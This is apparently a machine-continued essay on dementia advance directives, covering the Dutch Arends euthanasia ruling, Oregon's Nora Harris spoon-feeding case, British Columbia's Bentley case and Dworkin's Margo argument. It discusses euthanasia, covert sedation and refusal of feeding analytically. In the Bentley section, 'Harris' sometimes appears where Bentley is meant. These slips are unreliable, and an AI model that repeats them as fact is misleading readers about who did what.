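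In *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) conclude that a doctor cannot end the life of a patient who seems content, because her condition is not the one she feared. This would apply to a woman who wrote that life in a nursing home would be unbearable, but then settled in and enjoyed the singing. They also think a patient who acts as though she wants to live cannot have euthanasia. Both receive funding from the Dutch right-to-die society, so they have no obvious motive to read the ruling narrowly.

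That second conclusion is less secure, because a patient can be wretched most of the day and still tell her doctor that she wants to live. The ministers seem undecided about her. One passage of their letter says a doctor may not follow the directive if the patient's behavior shows that she no longer wants what she wrote, even if she lacks capacity. Another says a doctor cannot treat what a patient without capacity expresses as an attempt to withdraw the request. The Court's summary fits the second passage better, since its example is behavior showing that the patient's *condition* does not match the one her directive describes. Mrs Cornel was close to being a patient who is wretched most of the day but says she wants to live. Under the Court's test, her "not now" did not by itself prevent Arends from following the directive, and the outcome depended on how much she was suffering.

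The fifth step must therefore provide much of the protection that a patient's own refusal would normally give. Asscher and van de Vathorst find three kinds of suffering in the judgment: physical suffering from another illness, physical suffering from the dementia, and suffering from the state the dementia has put the patient in. The third is the hardest to assess. The patient must have described that state as unbearable in her directive, and her words or behavior must now show that she is suffering from it.

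They mention two cases from 2019 in which the review committees accepted such a finding. The patients were disoriented, angry, sad and completely dependent. The doctors had observed them at different times of day and talked to their families and carers, and in one case used a scheme to make the assessment more objective. These assessments were serious work, but the doctors were still estimating how someone else felt.

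### What the Court did not decide

Reports often made the ruling sound more sweeping than it was. No court had convicted Arends, yet DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020) said the Supreme Court had overturned a murder verdict against her.

The same article described the Court as "tearing up a written reprimand", though the sanction was by then a warning. Asscher and van de Vathorst also write that the Court nullified it. The Court quashed the central board's decision only in the interest of the law, and the board's chair insisted afterwards that the warning remained in force. Pijnakker agrees that this is formally correct, though in substance the warning has lost its basis. The review committee's finding also stands, because the Supreme Court has no power to overturn it. Buijsen concludes that Arends is not fully rehabilitated. Arends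 has since received a royal honor for increasing legal certainty about euthanasia in dementia.

The Court did not create a right to euthanasia or a duty to provide it. The ministers saw the ruling as confirming existing practice rather than setting a new norm, and advised doctors to tell patients early whether they would be willing to provide it.

The Court still requires a doctor to try to communicate meaningfully with the patient about their situation, but only for as long as that is possible. The doctor who wants to proceed is also the one who judges when communication is no longer possible. The consultants are the main check on her before the patient's death, and in Mrs Cornel's case both agreed with Arends.

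The Court gave little guidance on what to do when a patient sits up or pulls away. It told doctors to expect unpredictable behavior and upheld the district court's judgment, which relied on an expert's opinion that the movement in this case was a reflex. The ruling would be of little help to a doctor whose patient says "stop" and pushes the syringe away.

### Objections to the ruling

Buijsen's main complaint is about a phrase in the Act. A doctor may use a written request if the patient is "no longer capable of expressing her will". Taken literally, he argues, this applies only to someone in a deep coma, and Mrs Cornel expressed wishes all day long. The Supreme Court relied instead on parliamentary papers from twenty years earlier, which show that lawmakers had dementia in mind. Buijsen thinks this is the wrong way to read a law. Once a statute is public, what its drafters intended matters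 little, and the right interpretation is the one that best fits the law as a whole. (He takes the idea of "fit" from Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote about Margo.)

De Bontridder and Mijnssen defended the Court in NRC's *Euthanasie is juist niet het doden van een weerloze patient* (2020), arguing from the same parliamentary record that the doctor should be guided by what the patient, while competent, described as unbearable suffering. This won't satisfy Buijsen, who objects to relying on the record at all. But the literal reading also does badly on his own test, because the Act also requires unbearable suffering. Deeply comatose patients seldom experience that, so a clause meant only for such patients would have very little use.

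This reply rules out the coma reading but does not show that the Court's reading is right. The prosecutor had proposed an intermediate reading, in which the clause covers patients with dementia but stops applying when a patient says she wants to live. That reading also fits the text, and some of what the ministers told parliament supports it. The Court preferred its own reading because a directive is meant for exactly the time when its author can no longer judge such things. Whether that reason is sufficient depends on how much weight to give a wish to live when the person expressing it does not understand her situation, and parliamentary history cannot settle that question.

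Buijsen is also astonished that neither judgment refers to fundamental rights, although the procurator general had raised them repeatedly. The European Convention on Human Rights protects life and private life. In a 2011 Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights held that people have a right to decide how and when to die, provided they can decide freely. It added that states must prevent people from taking their own lives if they have not decided freely and with full understanding.

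Criticizing the Supreme Court for leaving this out is fair, but the omission may not have changed the result. Mrs Cornel had capacity when she signed the directive and none when Arends acted on it. If the free decision that counts is the one she made in writing, the Convention supports carrying it out. If she has to be able to decide at the time of death, the Convention counts against every euthanasia under the clause. The Strasbourg passages Buijsen cites are about people who take their own lives, so they do not settle which decision counts. He concedes that the Supreme Court may have found the best interpretation, but complains that it did not show this.

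Buijsen's last objection concerns the disciplinary case. The boards include doctors and judge by the profession's own standard, but the Supreme Court, made up entirely of lawyers, ruled that they had applied the wrong one. Buijsen asks whether a reasonably skilled doctor should end a patient's life without even trying to tell her, whatever the criminal law allows. Pijnakker agrees with the Court about the standard. She thinks the boards borrowed the committee's legal criteria and never properly asked what good care would have looked like for a doctor in Arends's position. She may well be right, but a board that did ask could still have agreed with Buijsen that the doctor should have tried to tell the patient.

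In 2017, about 220 doctors signed a newspaper advertisement declaring that they would not give a lethal injection to a patient with advanced dementia who could not confirm that she wanted to die. They wrote that their moral reluctance to end the life of a defenseless person was too great. That year Johan Legemaate, in a position paper for parliament that Pijnakker quotes, defended a degree of secrecy. He argued that if the directive is clear and the doctor has met the other criteria, the doctor has some room to choose the approach that least distresses the patient. The usual procedure will not always work, and lawmakers accepted this when they gave written requests legal force. The argument holds if the procedure itself would distress the patient, but if the prospect of dying distresses her, giving the sedative secretly also prevents her from showing that she objects.

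### The revised code and practice since

In November 2020 the review committees brought their code for doctors into line with the ruling. The revision, RTE's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, lets doctors interpret a directive and removes any obligation to ask a patient who can no longer express her will whether she wants to live or die. It leaves doctors to use their professional judgment to decide whether the patient is suffering unbearably. A committee later checks only whether the doctor could reasonably have reached that conclusion.

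The committees reversed their 2016 position on sedation. A doctor may now sedate a patient without capacity before euthanasia if there are signs that the patient may become restless, agitated or aggressive. If no meaningful communication is possible, the doctor need not discuss the time or method with the patient, because the conversation would be pointless and might be upsetting. The revised passages on carrying out euthanasia contain no instruction about what to do if the patient resists.

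Some of the revision is more demanding. Besides the usual consultant, the doctor will generally need to involve a second independent doctor with relevant expertise, such as a geriatrician, who gives an opinion on the patient's capacity, her suffering and any reasonable alternatives. The committees also suggest letting both doctors comment beforehand on how the euthanasia will be carried out. This could be a safeguard, because two outsiders would hear about a plan to put a sedative in the coffee while there was still time to object. If seeing two doctors would be too much for the patient, a single specialist consultant is enough.

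Jacob Kohnstamm, who chaired the committees, told a Dutch newspaper that doctors could now worry less about "putting a noose around their own necks". Bert Keizer, a doctor and philosopher who had opposed what Arends did, thought the new text reflected the ruling well but still disagreed with it. In the Tweede Kamer (2020), the SGP, a party opposed to the Euthanasia Act, asked how the committees could widen the rules without a political decision. The question is reasonable, but the committees were following the country's highest court, and parliament could have amended the Act.

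The ruling has also made another criminal trial less likely. The ministers announced that, with rare exceptions, prosecutors would no longer bring charges when the only dispute was how the doctor carried out the euthanasia. That would normally include disputes about hidden sedation or a patient's resistance, so the committees and disciplinary boards will mostly continue to handle them. In November 2020, prosecutors decided not to pursue another doctor over the 2017 euthanasia of a patient with advanced dementia.

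RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025* covers every case that year in which the committees found a lack of due care. None of these findings was based on an unclear directive, a hidden sedative or a patient's resistance. The grounds included a doctor's presence while the consultant saw the patient, a missing independent psychiatric opinion, inadequate coma checks, and drugs given by somebody other than the responsible doctor.

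Doctors still rarely end the life of a patient with dementia based on a directive alone. There were 14 such cases from 2012 through 2019. The committees counted 8 in 2023 and 6 in 2024, and assessed 11 in 2025, though some of those 11 may date from 2024 because the committees spent part of 2025 clearing a backlog. The 25 cases in three years are a clear increase, but euthanasia for dementia in general has also grown. Doctors reported 162 dementia cases in 2019 and 499 in 2025, out of 10,341 reports of euthanasia for all conditions.

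Most patients with dementia who want euthanasia still receive it while they can ask for it themselves. Doctors commonly advise them to have it at "five to twelve", shortly before they lose capacity. This avoids a clash with the directive, but patients may lose months or years that they would have enjoyed.

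## Why did an Oregon court refuse to stop the spoon-feeding of Nora Harris?

Mrs Cornel seemed to resist what Arends did to her. In Oregon that same year, Bill Harris asked a court to stop a care home from spoon-feeding his wife Nora, who also had advanced Alzheimer's disease but seemed to accept the feeding. When aides held a spoon to her lips, she opened her mouth and swallowed. Harris knew that she would die if they stopped, and the court ruled against him.

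### From the directive to the spoon

Nora Harris, a librarian and Virginia Woolf scholar, was diagnosed with early-onset Alzheimer's in July 2009, at 56. That September she signed an advance directive that she and her husband had hired a lawyer to prepare. In it she refused measures to prolong her life, including artificial nutrition and hydration. The directive dealt specifically with feeding by tube or drip, according to *Oregon orders woman spoon-fed despite advanced directive*, an Associated Press account on iNFOnews.

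In 2011 Nora Harris and her husband moved from California to Ashland, Oregon, partly for the state's assisted-dying law. She never used it, because a patient must be of sound mind both when she obtains the drugs and when she takes them. Her husband told legislators in *Advance Directive vs. Oregon Law* (Harris, 2018) that she was no longer of sound mind by the time she would have wanted them.

Earlier testimony by Nora Harris's husband, *Hearing Advance Directive SB494* (Harris, 2017), gives the fullest chronology. She weighed more than 160 pounds when she entered Fern Gardens, a memory care home, in January 2013. Three years later she weighed 100 pounds, after losing about 20 pounds in two months, and she went into hospice care. Her weight fell to about 90 pounds and then began to rise. When the hospice care ended, her husband learned that the staff were spoon-feeding her.

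Nora had been eating finger food. By her husband's account, an official from the state ombudsman's office, which protects people in long-term care, told the home to serve her the same meals as everyone else, such as meat and potatoes. She couldn't use a fork, so the staff had to feed her. Her rapid weight loss would be an understandable reason for an official to step in, but her husband saw it as the disease taking its course. He told KFF Health News, in *Despite Advance Directive, Dementia Patient Denied Last Wish, Says Spouse*, that Nora's own position had been that once she could no longer feed herself, that was it.

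### The ruling and its grounds

The case came before Judge Patricia Crain of the Jackson County Circuit Court in July 2016. The Harrises' daughter testified that her mother would certainly have refused the spoon and "did not want to be treated like a baby". Two close friends testified that Nora would not have wanted anything to prolong her life. Crain seems to have believed them, but she ruled against the family. She told them that, from what they described, Nora "would hate this", and that she was not happy about the decision.

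Crain therefore ruled on legal grounds, not because she thought Nora Harris would have wanted the feeding. One obstacle to stopping it was the wording of the directive, which mentioned only artificial feeding. Eric Foster, Nora's court-appointed lawyer, pointed out that she had not explicitly refused help with eating, and the ombudsman, Fred Steele, also thought the text was not specific enough.

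State rules for care homes were another reason, and the one Crain herself gave, according to the Associated Press. Homes had to offer residents three nutritious meals a day and help them eat if they could not manage alone. Steele said the rule was meant to prevent elder abuse. Staff had to prompt a resident with food, and she could then eat it or not.

The last obstacle was the limit on Bill Harris's authority as guardian. In Oregon a guardian could have artificial nutrition withheld, but not ordinary food. His wife had signed her directive under California law, which he argued counted help with eating as health care and so let him refuse it for her. But *SB 494* (2017), a fact sheet from Oregon Right to Life, an advocacy group that opposed him, explains that Oregon applied its own law to directives from other states. If he was right about California law, the couple's move to Oregon, which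 had an assisted-dying law, kept her from dying as she wanted.

Even if Nora Harris's directive had explicitly refused spoon-feeding, the court probably would not have stopped it. After the ruling, a doctor asked Oregon's Department of Human Services whether it could require care homes to honor a written refusal of spoon-feeding. The department replied five months later, in May 2017, that a directive could contain only instructions about health care, and that the legal definition of artificial nutrition excluded food given "by cup, hand, bottle, drinking straw or eating utensil". A written refusal of hand-feeding would therefore have had no legal force.

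The department's reading is the more likely one, because the section it cited requires reasonable efforts to offer food and drink by mouth even after artificial feeding has stopped. But the reading is open to some doubt. Oregon defines health care as the "treatment or care of disease", including decisions about artificial nutrition, and a list that begins with "including" need not be complete. Feeding a woman whose disease has left her unable to use a fork could count as care of that disease.

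### No appeal and no precedent

An appeals specialist told Bill Harris that he had a good case because the dispute was about law, not facts. The specialist also said that an appeal would cost about $10,000, take 18 to 36 months, and end at once if Nora died. Harris did not expect her to live that long and decided not to appeal. She died just under 15 months after the ruling, so an appeal would almost certainly have ended without a decision. Crain's decision does not bind any other court, because only a ruling on appeal would have set a precedent.

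By the summer of 2017 Nora's weight had risen to 102 or 103 pounds. Her husband learned that the staff were giving her optional snacks as well as the three required meals, and he considered going back to court over the snacks. The home's administrator, Lynn Rawlins, said, "We have to feed them until they stop opening their mouths." She said this applied even if they choke, unless feeding does more harm than good.

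Nora Harris died on October 11, 2017. KFF Health News' *Dementia Patient At Center of Spoon-Feeding Controversy Dies* reported that she accepted food until her last days. Her husband testified that staff were still trying to feed her six days before her death, when she could no longer swallow, and that her doctor ordered them to stop only on October 9. He blamed the delay on fear of the ombudsman. A hospice social worker had suggested to him that his lawsuit had made everyone around Nora cautious.

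The doctor, Karen Kahn, called the case "one gigantic gray zone". She thought caregivers should feed a patient who accepts and swallows food, but she also said that, according to research, feeding people with end-stage dementia does not prolong their lives. That is hard to reconcile with Nora's history. She twice fell to 90 pounds and, by her husband's account, recovered when staff coaxed her to eat. The lawsuit was based on the assumption that spoon-feeding was keeping her alive.

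### What the open mouth meant

Foster relied on Harris's behavior as well as the wording of the directive. He argued that the best evidence was "her current desire to eat", and that by opening her mouth and swallowing she had in effect changed her mind. Her husband replied that these actions were a reflex left over from six decades of habit.

Alex Schadenberg of the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition argued that anyone who can still open her mouth for food is making a cognitive choice (Smith, *Oregon Man Opposes Wife's Feeding*). That claim is too strong, because a reflex can also open the mouth. Beth Kallmyer of the Alzheimer's Association found it hard to tell reflex from desire, but thought it would also be hard to say that a patient who opens her mouth and eats doesn't want the food.

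According to Foster's brief, Nora sometimes ate and sometimes did not, which is some evidence that her eating was not purely a reflex, though she may have been more alert on some days than on others. Either way, "changed her mind" is a poor description. To change her mind about the directive, she would have needed some idea of what she had decided and what would happen if she stopped eating, and by then she did not understand her own situation. At most she wanted the food. It is much harder to say whether that amounts to a wish to go on living, and Crain could decide the case without answering that question.

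### Margot Bentley

In British Columbia, the courts did treat a patient's eating as her answer. Margot Bentley was a retired nurse who had cared for people with severe dementia before she developed Alzheimer's disease. (She is not Margo, the cheerful patient in Dworkin's thought experiment. Nobody described Margot Bentley as cheerful.)

In *Bentley v. Maplewood Seniors Care Society* (2015), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia quotes the statement Margaret Bentley signed in 1991. She wanted to die and not "be kept alive by artificial means or 'heroic measures'" if she had no reasonable expectation of recovering from extreme disability. The list that followed included "no nourishment or liquids". She also asked for euthanasia if she could no longer recognize her family.

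By 2013 she had not spoken for three years and sat slumped most of the day with her eyes closed. At meals an aide rested a spoon or glass on her lower lip. The aide fed her if she opened her mouth and stopped if she kept it closed after a couple of tries. That August her family asked a court to stop the feeding.

The first judge turned them down in February 2014 on every point. He thought "no nourishment or liquids" most likely meant no *artificial* feeding, because it came under the sentence about artificial means. A second statement, which Bentley's husband had found in 2011, refused tube feeding but implied that she would still get food and water. The judge also held that spoon-feeding was personal care, while a directive in British Columbia can cover only health care. He found that Bentley could decide for herself whether to eat, and was consenting each time she did. He said that stopping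 the spoon-feeding would have been neglect even if she had lacked capacity.

The finding of capacity is the weakest part of the ruling. A woman who recognizes nobody can hardly understand that she will die if she stops eating, or weigh that prospect. The judge found capacity by starting from the legal presumption that every adult has it, which the family had to disprove, and by defining the decision narrowly as whether to accept food and drink. He gave weight to her preference for certain flavors and to her eating more on some occasions than on others. Spokane Public Radio's *If You Have Dementia, Can You Hasten Death As You Wished?* (2015) describes a video her daughter had made, in which Harris also opened her mouth for an empty spoon. Both observations may be accurate, because the touch of the spoon could have opened her mouth by reflex and her tastes could have determined how much she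 then ate.

In *Can An Advance Directive Ever Justify Cessation of Eating*, the bioethicist Klugman objected that the care home's position was inconsistent. It treated Harris's taking the spoon as consent, but he expected that if she refused the spoon, the home would say she lacked capacity and feed her by tube. He was mistaken about this, because the home's position before the Court of Appeal was that it would respect her refusal if she closed her mouth and would not use a tube. But he was right that she lacked the cognitive capacity that consent normally requires.

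The family appealed only on whether holding a spoon to Bentley's lips was battery, meaning unlawful touching. The Court of Appeal held that it was not, because the prompt could not be separated from the feeding she accepted. Justice Newbury added that courts will give effect to a patient's present wishes "even in the face of prior directives, whether clear or not". Newbury did not need to go that far, since nobody had appealed the finding that Bentley's statements were unclear. Bentley died in November 2016, according to Toujours Vivant-Not Dead Yet's *Bentley Case Summary*.

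If an American court adopted Newbury's principle that present acceptance outweighs even a clear directive, that principle would be a greater obstacle to someone like Nora Harris than Crain's ruling. Legislators can amend the definition of health care behind that ruling, but Newbury's principle would defeat any written refusal of food if the patient later opened her mouth to eat. The Dutch Supreme Court took nearly the opposite position when it told doctors not to treat the words of a patient without capacity as an automatic withdrawal of her request.

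### Senate Bill 494 and Oregon's new form

Oregon had not changed its directive form since 1993. Senate Bill 494, introduced in 2017, was meant to update the form and set up a committee to review it regularly. Oregon Right to Life warned that the bill would let surrogates withhold ordinary food and water from conscious patients with dementia, and used the Harris case as its main example.

The group conceded that the bill did not change the definition of artificial nutrition. But the form used the phrase "tube feeding", and the bill removed the definition of that phrase from the statute. The group argued that an appointed committee could then redefine it, or a court could read it to include spoon-feeding. The bill would also have deleted the clause that applied Oregon law to directives from other states, and that clause had defeated Bill Harris's California argument. These fears had some basis,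 because Crain had told the family that she was unhappy with the result, and a judge in her position might well use an ambiguity if there were one.

Later amendments dealt with much of this. *SB 494 B Staff Measure Summary* (Stone, 2017) records that the legislature and governor would have to ratify any new form before it took effect. The Senate passed the bill 17 to 13 on June 8 (Oregon Senate Majority Office, *Advance directives bill provides voice in end-of-life choices*, 2017), but it did not become law.

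Bill Harris wanted the change that the bill's opponents feared, but he told legislators that SB 494 did not address assisted feeding and that a workshop on drafting it had deliberately set the subject aside. He wanted the form to have a separate part for people with dementia, where they could record a refusal of assisted feeding that no care-home rule could override.

A similar bill, House Bill 4135, took effect in June 2018, according to LegiScan's *OR HB4135* (2018). Oregon Right to Life's *House Bill 4135 Fact Sheet* (2018) repeated the warning about food and fluids. Bill Harris supported the bill "as a first step", but noted that it also left assisted feeding unchanged. The committee it created first met in 2019, and legislators adopted a revised advance directive form in 2021. Oregon Health Authority's *Advance Directive Advisory Committee* lists that form as current.

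### Refusing the spoon in writing

Just before Nora Harris died, the nonprofit End of Life Washington published a two-page form for people with dementia who do not want hand-feeding at the end of life. The form, described in Michigan Public's *Should Patients With Dementia Be Able To Decline Spoon-Feeding?*, sets out a compromise known as comfort feeding. Caregivers keep offering food and drink for as long as the patient accepts them, without coaxing. They stop if the patient seems indifferent, turns away, spits the food out, coughs or chokes.

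If comfort feeding had been the rule at Fern Gardens, Nora might have died sooner. Her husband said that coaxing had brought her back from 90 pounds, and Rawlins believed the home had to keep feeding residents who choked. But her husband asked the court to stop the spoon-feeding, and comfort feeding would not have done that, because Nora took the food on most days.

Under another clause in the form, a "reflexive opening" of the mouth is not consent. Bob Free, a lawyer who helped draft it, called the test fairly objective and thought it would be clear in real life. The two lawsuits suggest otherwise, since Foster and Bill Harris could both have signed this form and still disagreed about every meal. The clause would be more useful if it specified what the aide should look for, such as whether the patient also opens her mouth for an empty spoon.

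In a pamphlet quoted by Spokane Public Radio, the advocacy group Compassion & Choices warns people who are fasting to death that even small amounts of food and water cause cramps and make the process harder. If that also holds for patients with dementia, a few spoonfuls a day might be less comfortable than either full meals or no food at all.

Judith Schwarz of End of Life Choices New York pointed out that the form's conditions are usually met only in the last stage of dementia, while some of the people she advises want to refuse food earlier to die sooner. Stephen Drake of the disability rights group Not Dead Yet thought the form went too far. He called it a "door-opener" and noted that the refusal of tube feeding had also begun as a narrow exception.

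### Treatment or basic care

Competent adults in the United States can refuse a feeding tube. They can also voluntarily stop eating and drinking (VSED), which usually leads to death within two weeks. In Oregon, people can use a directive to refuse a feeding tube after they lose capacity, but they can't use one for VSED. The usual explanation is that tube feeding is medical treatment, while spoon-feeding is basic care.

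Calling spoon-feeding basic care does not justify treating it differently from tube-feeding. A competent person may refuse basic care too, as the judge in Bentley's case acknowledged. Either way, the patient can no longer feed herself and someone else is keeping her alive. Klugman asks whether spoon-feeding would become medical if a nurse held the spoon instead of a volunteer. If a woman's earlier decision has enough authority to stop tube-feeding, it is hard to see why it should not also stop spoon-feeding. Denying it that authority also gives people a reason to stop eating early, while they still can, much as Dutch patients choose euthanasia at "five to twelve".

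A better argument against honoring the refusal is that the patient may be hungry and not understand why nobody brings her food. Someone fasting by choice can ask for food at any time, so she confirms her decision each day she doesn't ask, but a patient with advanced dementia can't confirm hers. If she is hungry, her aides will have to keep food from her without being able to explain why. Newbury called it "a grave thing" to ask caregivers to stand by while a patient starves.

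Advocates reply that death by voluntarily stopping eating and drinking (VSED) is usually peaceful. In a 2003 survey, Oregon nurses who had helped more than 100 such patients gave the quality of the deaths a median score of 8 out of 9. But those patients had chosen to fast and knew why they were thirsty, so the result may not apply to someone who doesn't understand why they are thirsty.

The philosopher Timothy Kirk considered a fictional patient, Mrs F, who had decided to stop eating once her dementia was advanced, but then kept forgetting and asking for food. Her family reminded her each time. Kirk thought they should feed her, and he is surely right about a patient who asks. His argument applies less strongly to Nora Harris, who did not ask for food but opened her mouth when a spoon touched it, which is much weaker evidence of hunger.

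Surrogates could also abuse the power to stop hand-feeding. Bill Harris was paying $72,000 a year for his wife's care and expected to use up his savings. Nothing suggests that money was his motive (he had put off retirement for eight years to pay the bills), but another surrogate in his position might be less scrupulous, and an aide has no way to tell the difference. This risk is a good reason to require a clear written refusal and an outside check before anyone stops hand-feeding, but once a refusal has passed that check, the risk is a weak reason to ignore it. Honoring a refusal is easiest to defend when the patient wrote specifically about hand-feeding and now shows no sign of hunger or pleasure in food. Nora Harris's directive did not specifically address hand-feeding, though her family's testimony partly made up for this, and the two sides never agreed on whether she still showed hunger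 or pleasure in food.

### American law in 2025 and 2026

The law professor Thaddeus Mason Pope lists the main court decisions on refusing food and drink by directive in *Court Decisions on Advance VSED*. In April 2025, the list contained one American case, Nora Harris's. The ruling came from a court in one county and was not appealed, so it gives judges elsewhere very little guidance.

Statutes therefore matter more, and they vary by state. Nearly two dozen states had laws on assisted feeding, and many of those laws prohibited stopping it, according to a July 2017 survey compiled by Charles Sabatino of the American Bar Association and reported by KFF Health News. Only Idaho appeared to let a surrogate withdraw assisted feeding under a valid directive, but a Boise lawyer who had worked on the Idaho act doubted that this would help a patient without decision-making capacity. Some of these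 laws may have changed since.

Oregon's central definition has not changed. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Definitions for ORS 127.505 to 127.660*, current through early 2026, still excludes food given by cup, hand or utensil from its definition of artificial nutrition. An advance directive now includes any supplementary document its author attaches, so an Oregonian can add a page refusing spoon-feeding, and her surrogate would at least know what she wanted. But the surrogate can still make only health care decisions, and the state's definition of health care is the same as when the department said that hand-feeding fell outside it.

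## Should Margo's contentment outweigh a directive?

Philosophers keep returning to Margo because she took pleasure in nearly everything, whereas nobody could establish whether Nora Harris still took pleasure in food. Since nobody disputes Margo's happiness, philosophers can ask whether a person's earlier refusal should still bind others when the life she refused has turned out well for her.

### The real Margo and the invented directive

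Andrew Firlik was a medical student when he met Margo, a 55-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, and he wrote about her in 1991. In *Advance Directives: The Principle of Determining Authenticity*, Carter (2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember people's names. In *Losing persons*, Milford (2025) quotes Firlik calling her "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known". Firlik saw something graceful in her decline and wondered how she kept a sense of self.

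Dworkin invented the directive in *Life's Dominion* (1993), where he asks readers to suppose that Margo had signed it before she became ill. In one version she refuses treatment for any life-threatening illness she gets after developing dementia. In another she asks that "she should be killed as soon and as painlessly as possible".

In the Dutch and Oregon cases, people argued about what the patient felt and what her document meant. Dworkin stipulates both, so his version of Margo's case is a good test of principle but a poor guide to how often contentment and directives clash. The real Margo may never have minded the prospect of dementia.

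### The argument from autonomy

Dworkin defends the directive by appealing to both Margo's autonomy and her own good. He worked out the argument from autonomy before he wrote about her. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) asks why we should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. One possible reason, which he calls the evidentiary view, is that people usually know their own interests best. If this view were right, a dementia directive would carry little weight, because its author is guessing about a condition she has never been in.

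Dworkin rejects the view that we respect people's choices because they are the best judges of their own interests. We let people smoke even when they agree they would be better off stopping, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it. Neither the smoker nor the patient is choosing what is best for herself, so we must have some other reason for respecting their choices.

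Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view. Autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own sense of what matters, and so "lead our own lives rather than being led along them". They needn't do it well. Plenty of people are inconsistent or weak-willed, and some largely waste the capacity, but others must still respect it. Applied to Margo, the argument goes like this:

1. The point of autonomy is to protect a person's capacity to shape her life by her own values.
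2. A patient with serious dementia has lost that capacity, so her present choices no longer have the authority of autonomous ones.
3. Whether her life ends with years of dementia is part of its shape, so she was using the capacity when she decided about this in advance.
4. She did not change her mind while she still had the capacity.
5. Respect for her autonomy therefore requires others to follow the directive, even against what she wants now.

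The capacity in the second premise is more general than decision-making capacity. A patient might understand a choice between staying at home and entering an institution, but be unable to see how that choice fits into her life as a whole. The capacity also has to last, because giving structure to a life takes time, so Dworkin denies that a patient who is only occasionally lucid has autonomy during her lucid intervals.

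To support the conclusion, Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood and then begs for a transfusion. If the man is of sound mind, doctors should give it. This could be because his refusal was only ever evidence of what he would want when the time came, or because begging is a new exercise of autonomy that replaces the earlier one. To separate these explanations, Dworkin supposes that an accident has deranged the man, who will later recover and be appalled that he received blood. Dworkin thinks a transfusion would now violate the man's autonomy, even though he wants it. The refusal must therefore have been more than evidence, and the man can cancel it only while he still has the capacity for autonomy.

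One could object that the man's later horror is what matters here. Dworkin answers with another variation, in which a man of sound mind begs for blood and everybody knows he will regret it tomorrow. Doctors should still give it, so Dworkin infers that regret does not decide the matter. This doesn't quite follow, because expected regret may still be what makes it wrong to act on an incompetent request, even though it cannot override a competent one. Margo will never recover and be appalled, so if regret does matter for the deranged man, his case is a poor guide to hers.

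Dworkin admits that his argument has austere consequences. If a patient with dementia refused treatment in advance but now pleads to live, her right to autonomy requires doctors to withhold it. He allows that they may be unable to do this, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but insists that treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limits precedent autonomy to people who made such a decision themselves. If relatives infer from a woman's character that she would have refused antibiotics, they may be guessing sensibly about her interests, but they are not carrying out a choice she made.

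### The argument from her own good

Dworkin argued in 1993 that following the directive would be good for Margo as well as respecting her autonomy. This challenges a view someone could otherwise hold, that autonomy is a reason to follow the directive while kindness is a reason to put her current contentment first.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, such as an interest in being warm on a cold day. Critical interests are interests in our lives going in accordance with our values. Graham (2020) explains in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* that, for Dworkin, critical interests do not belong to a particular time, and that satisfying one can improve a person's life without her knowing.

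The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a sailor who cared about his beautiful wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake after he dies, even though he can no longer enjoy it. By contrast, it would be pointless to give a grown woman dolls because she once enjoyed playing with them.

Dworkin then argues as follows:

1. Critical interests matter more to how well a life goes than experiential interests do.
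2. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she has no present opinion about her critical interests.
3. She still has critical interests, because they concern her whole life, including the part she is living now.
4. The directive records the last opinion she formed about them.
5. Following it is therefore in her best interests, even though she loses years of pleasure.

Carter thinks Dworkin's arguments from autonomy and beneficence reach the same answer because both depend on which decision best reflects Margo's authentic self. If so, the argument from beneficence adds less support than it seems to, since anyone who doubts that a life needs this kind of unity can reject both.

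Dworkin's argument can also require doctors to prolong a patient's misery. If dementia made the self-described fighter wretched, her last considered opinion would still favor treatment, so on his argument doctors should treat her. This matters to anyone drawn to his view because it seems to spare people a bad end.

### Antibiotics and a lethal drug

Dworkin treats Margo's two imagined directives alike. His premises are about who has authority over her life and what makes it better as a whole, and they apply equally whether she dies of untreated pneumonia or an injection. His conclusion therefore goes much further than an ordinary defense of living wills.

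A competent patient has a right to refuse antibiotics but no comparable right to have somebody kill her. Even Dutch law would not let a doctor kill Margo, because she is not suffering in the way doctors judged Mrs Cornel to be. Precedent autonomy can only preserve rights Margo had when she was competent, so it could cover her refusal of antibiotics but would not by itself justify killing her. For that, Dworkin also needs the argument from her own good, which would have to show that death benefits a happy woman enough to justify a doctor causing it.

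The directives would also take effect at different times. If Margo had refused treatment, she might live for years before she caught a dangerous infection. Norman Cantor, who does not want to live into deep dementia himself, worried about this delay. Philippa Byers's *Eudaimonia and well-being* describes his proposal that people should be able to have food and drink withdrawn at a stage they specify, with sedation to prevent discomfort. If Margo got pneumonia, she would already be ill when doctors had to decide, though she might soon be painting again after a course of tablets. If she had asked to be killed, a doctor could give her the drug at any time, even while she was well and cheerful.

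One can therefore consistently accept her refusal of treatment and reject her request to be killed. But if killing her is wrong *because she is content*, her contentment is also a reason to give her the tablets. Most of Dworkin's critics think she should be given them.

### Deciding for the patient who is there now

Dresser (1995) argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* that others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten patients' deaths when those patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. One of her reasons, which she had already given in 1986, is that a surrogate's decision can affect only a patient's present and future, not her past. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but the surrogate should consider her as she is now.

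Dworkin can reply that people do satisfy past interests in the present, as when someone looks after the dead sailor's boat. He would add that Margo's critical interests are still hers, so they are not really past. This is a good answer to the claim that past interests can no longer be satisfied, but it does less to show that they should outweigh her present contentment. Preserving the boat doesn't harm the dead sailor, whereas Margo would lose a life she enjoys. A closer comparison would be with an old sailor who lives happily on board, has forgotten his plans for the boat, and has to leave it so that others can carry them out.

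Dresser also objects that people who sign directives cannot know what dementia will be like for them, or what care will be available. She doubts that Dworkin's account of interests fits most people, because many of us take life one day at a time and it is often hard to separate our projects from the things we simply enjoy. Dworkin could answer that he is defending people who do care about the shape of their lives and took the trouble to write this down.

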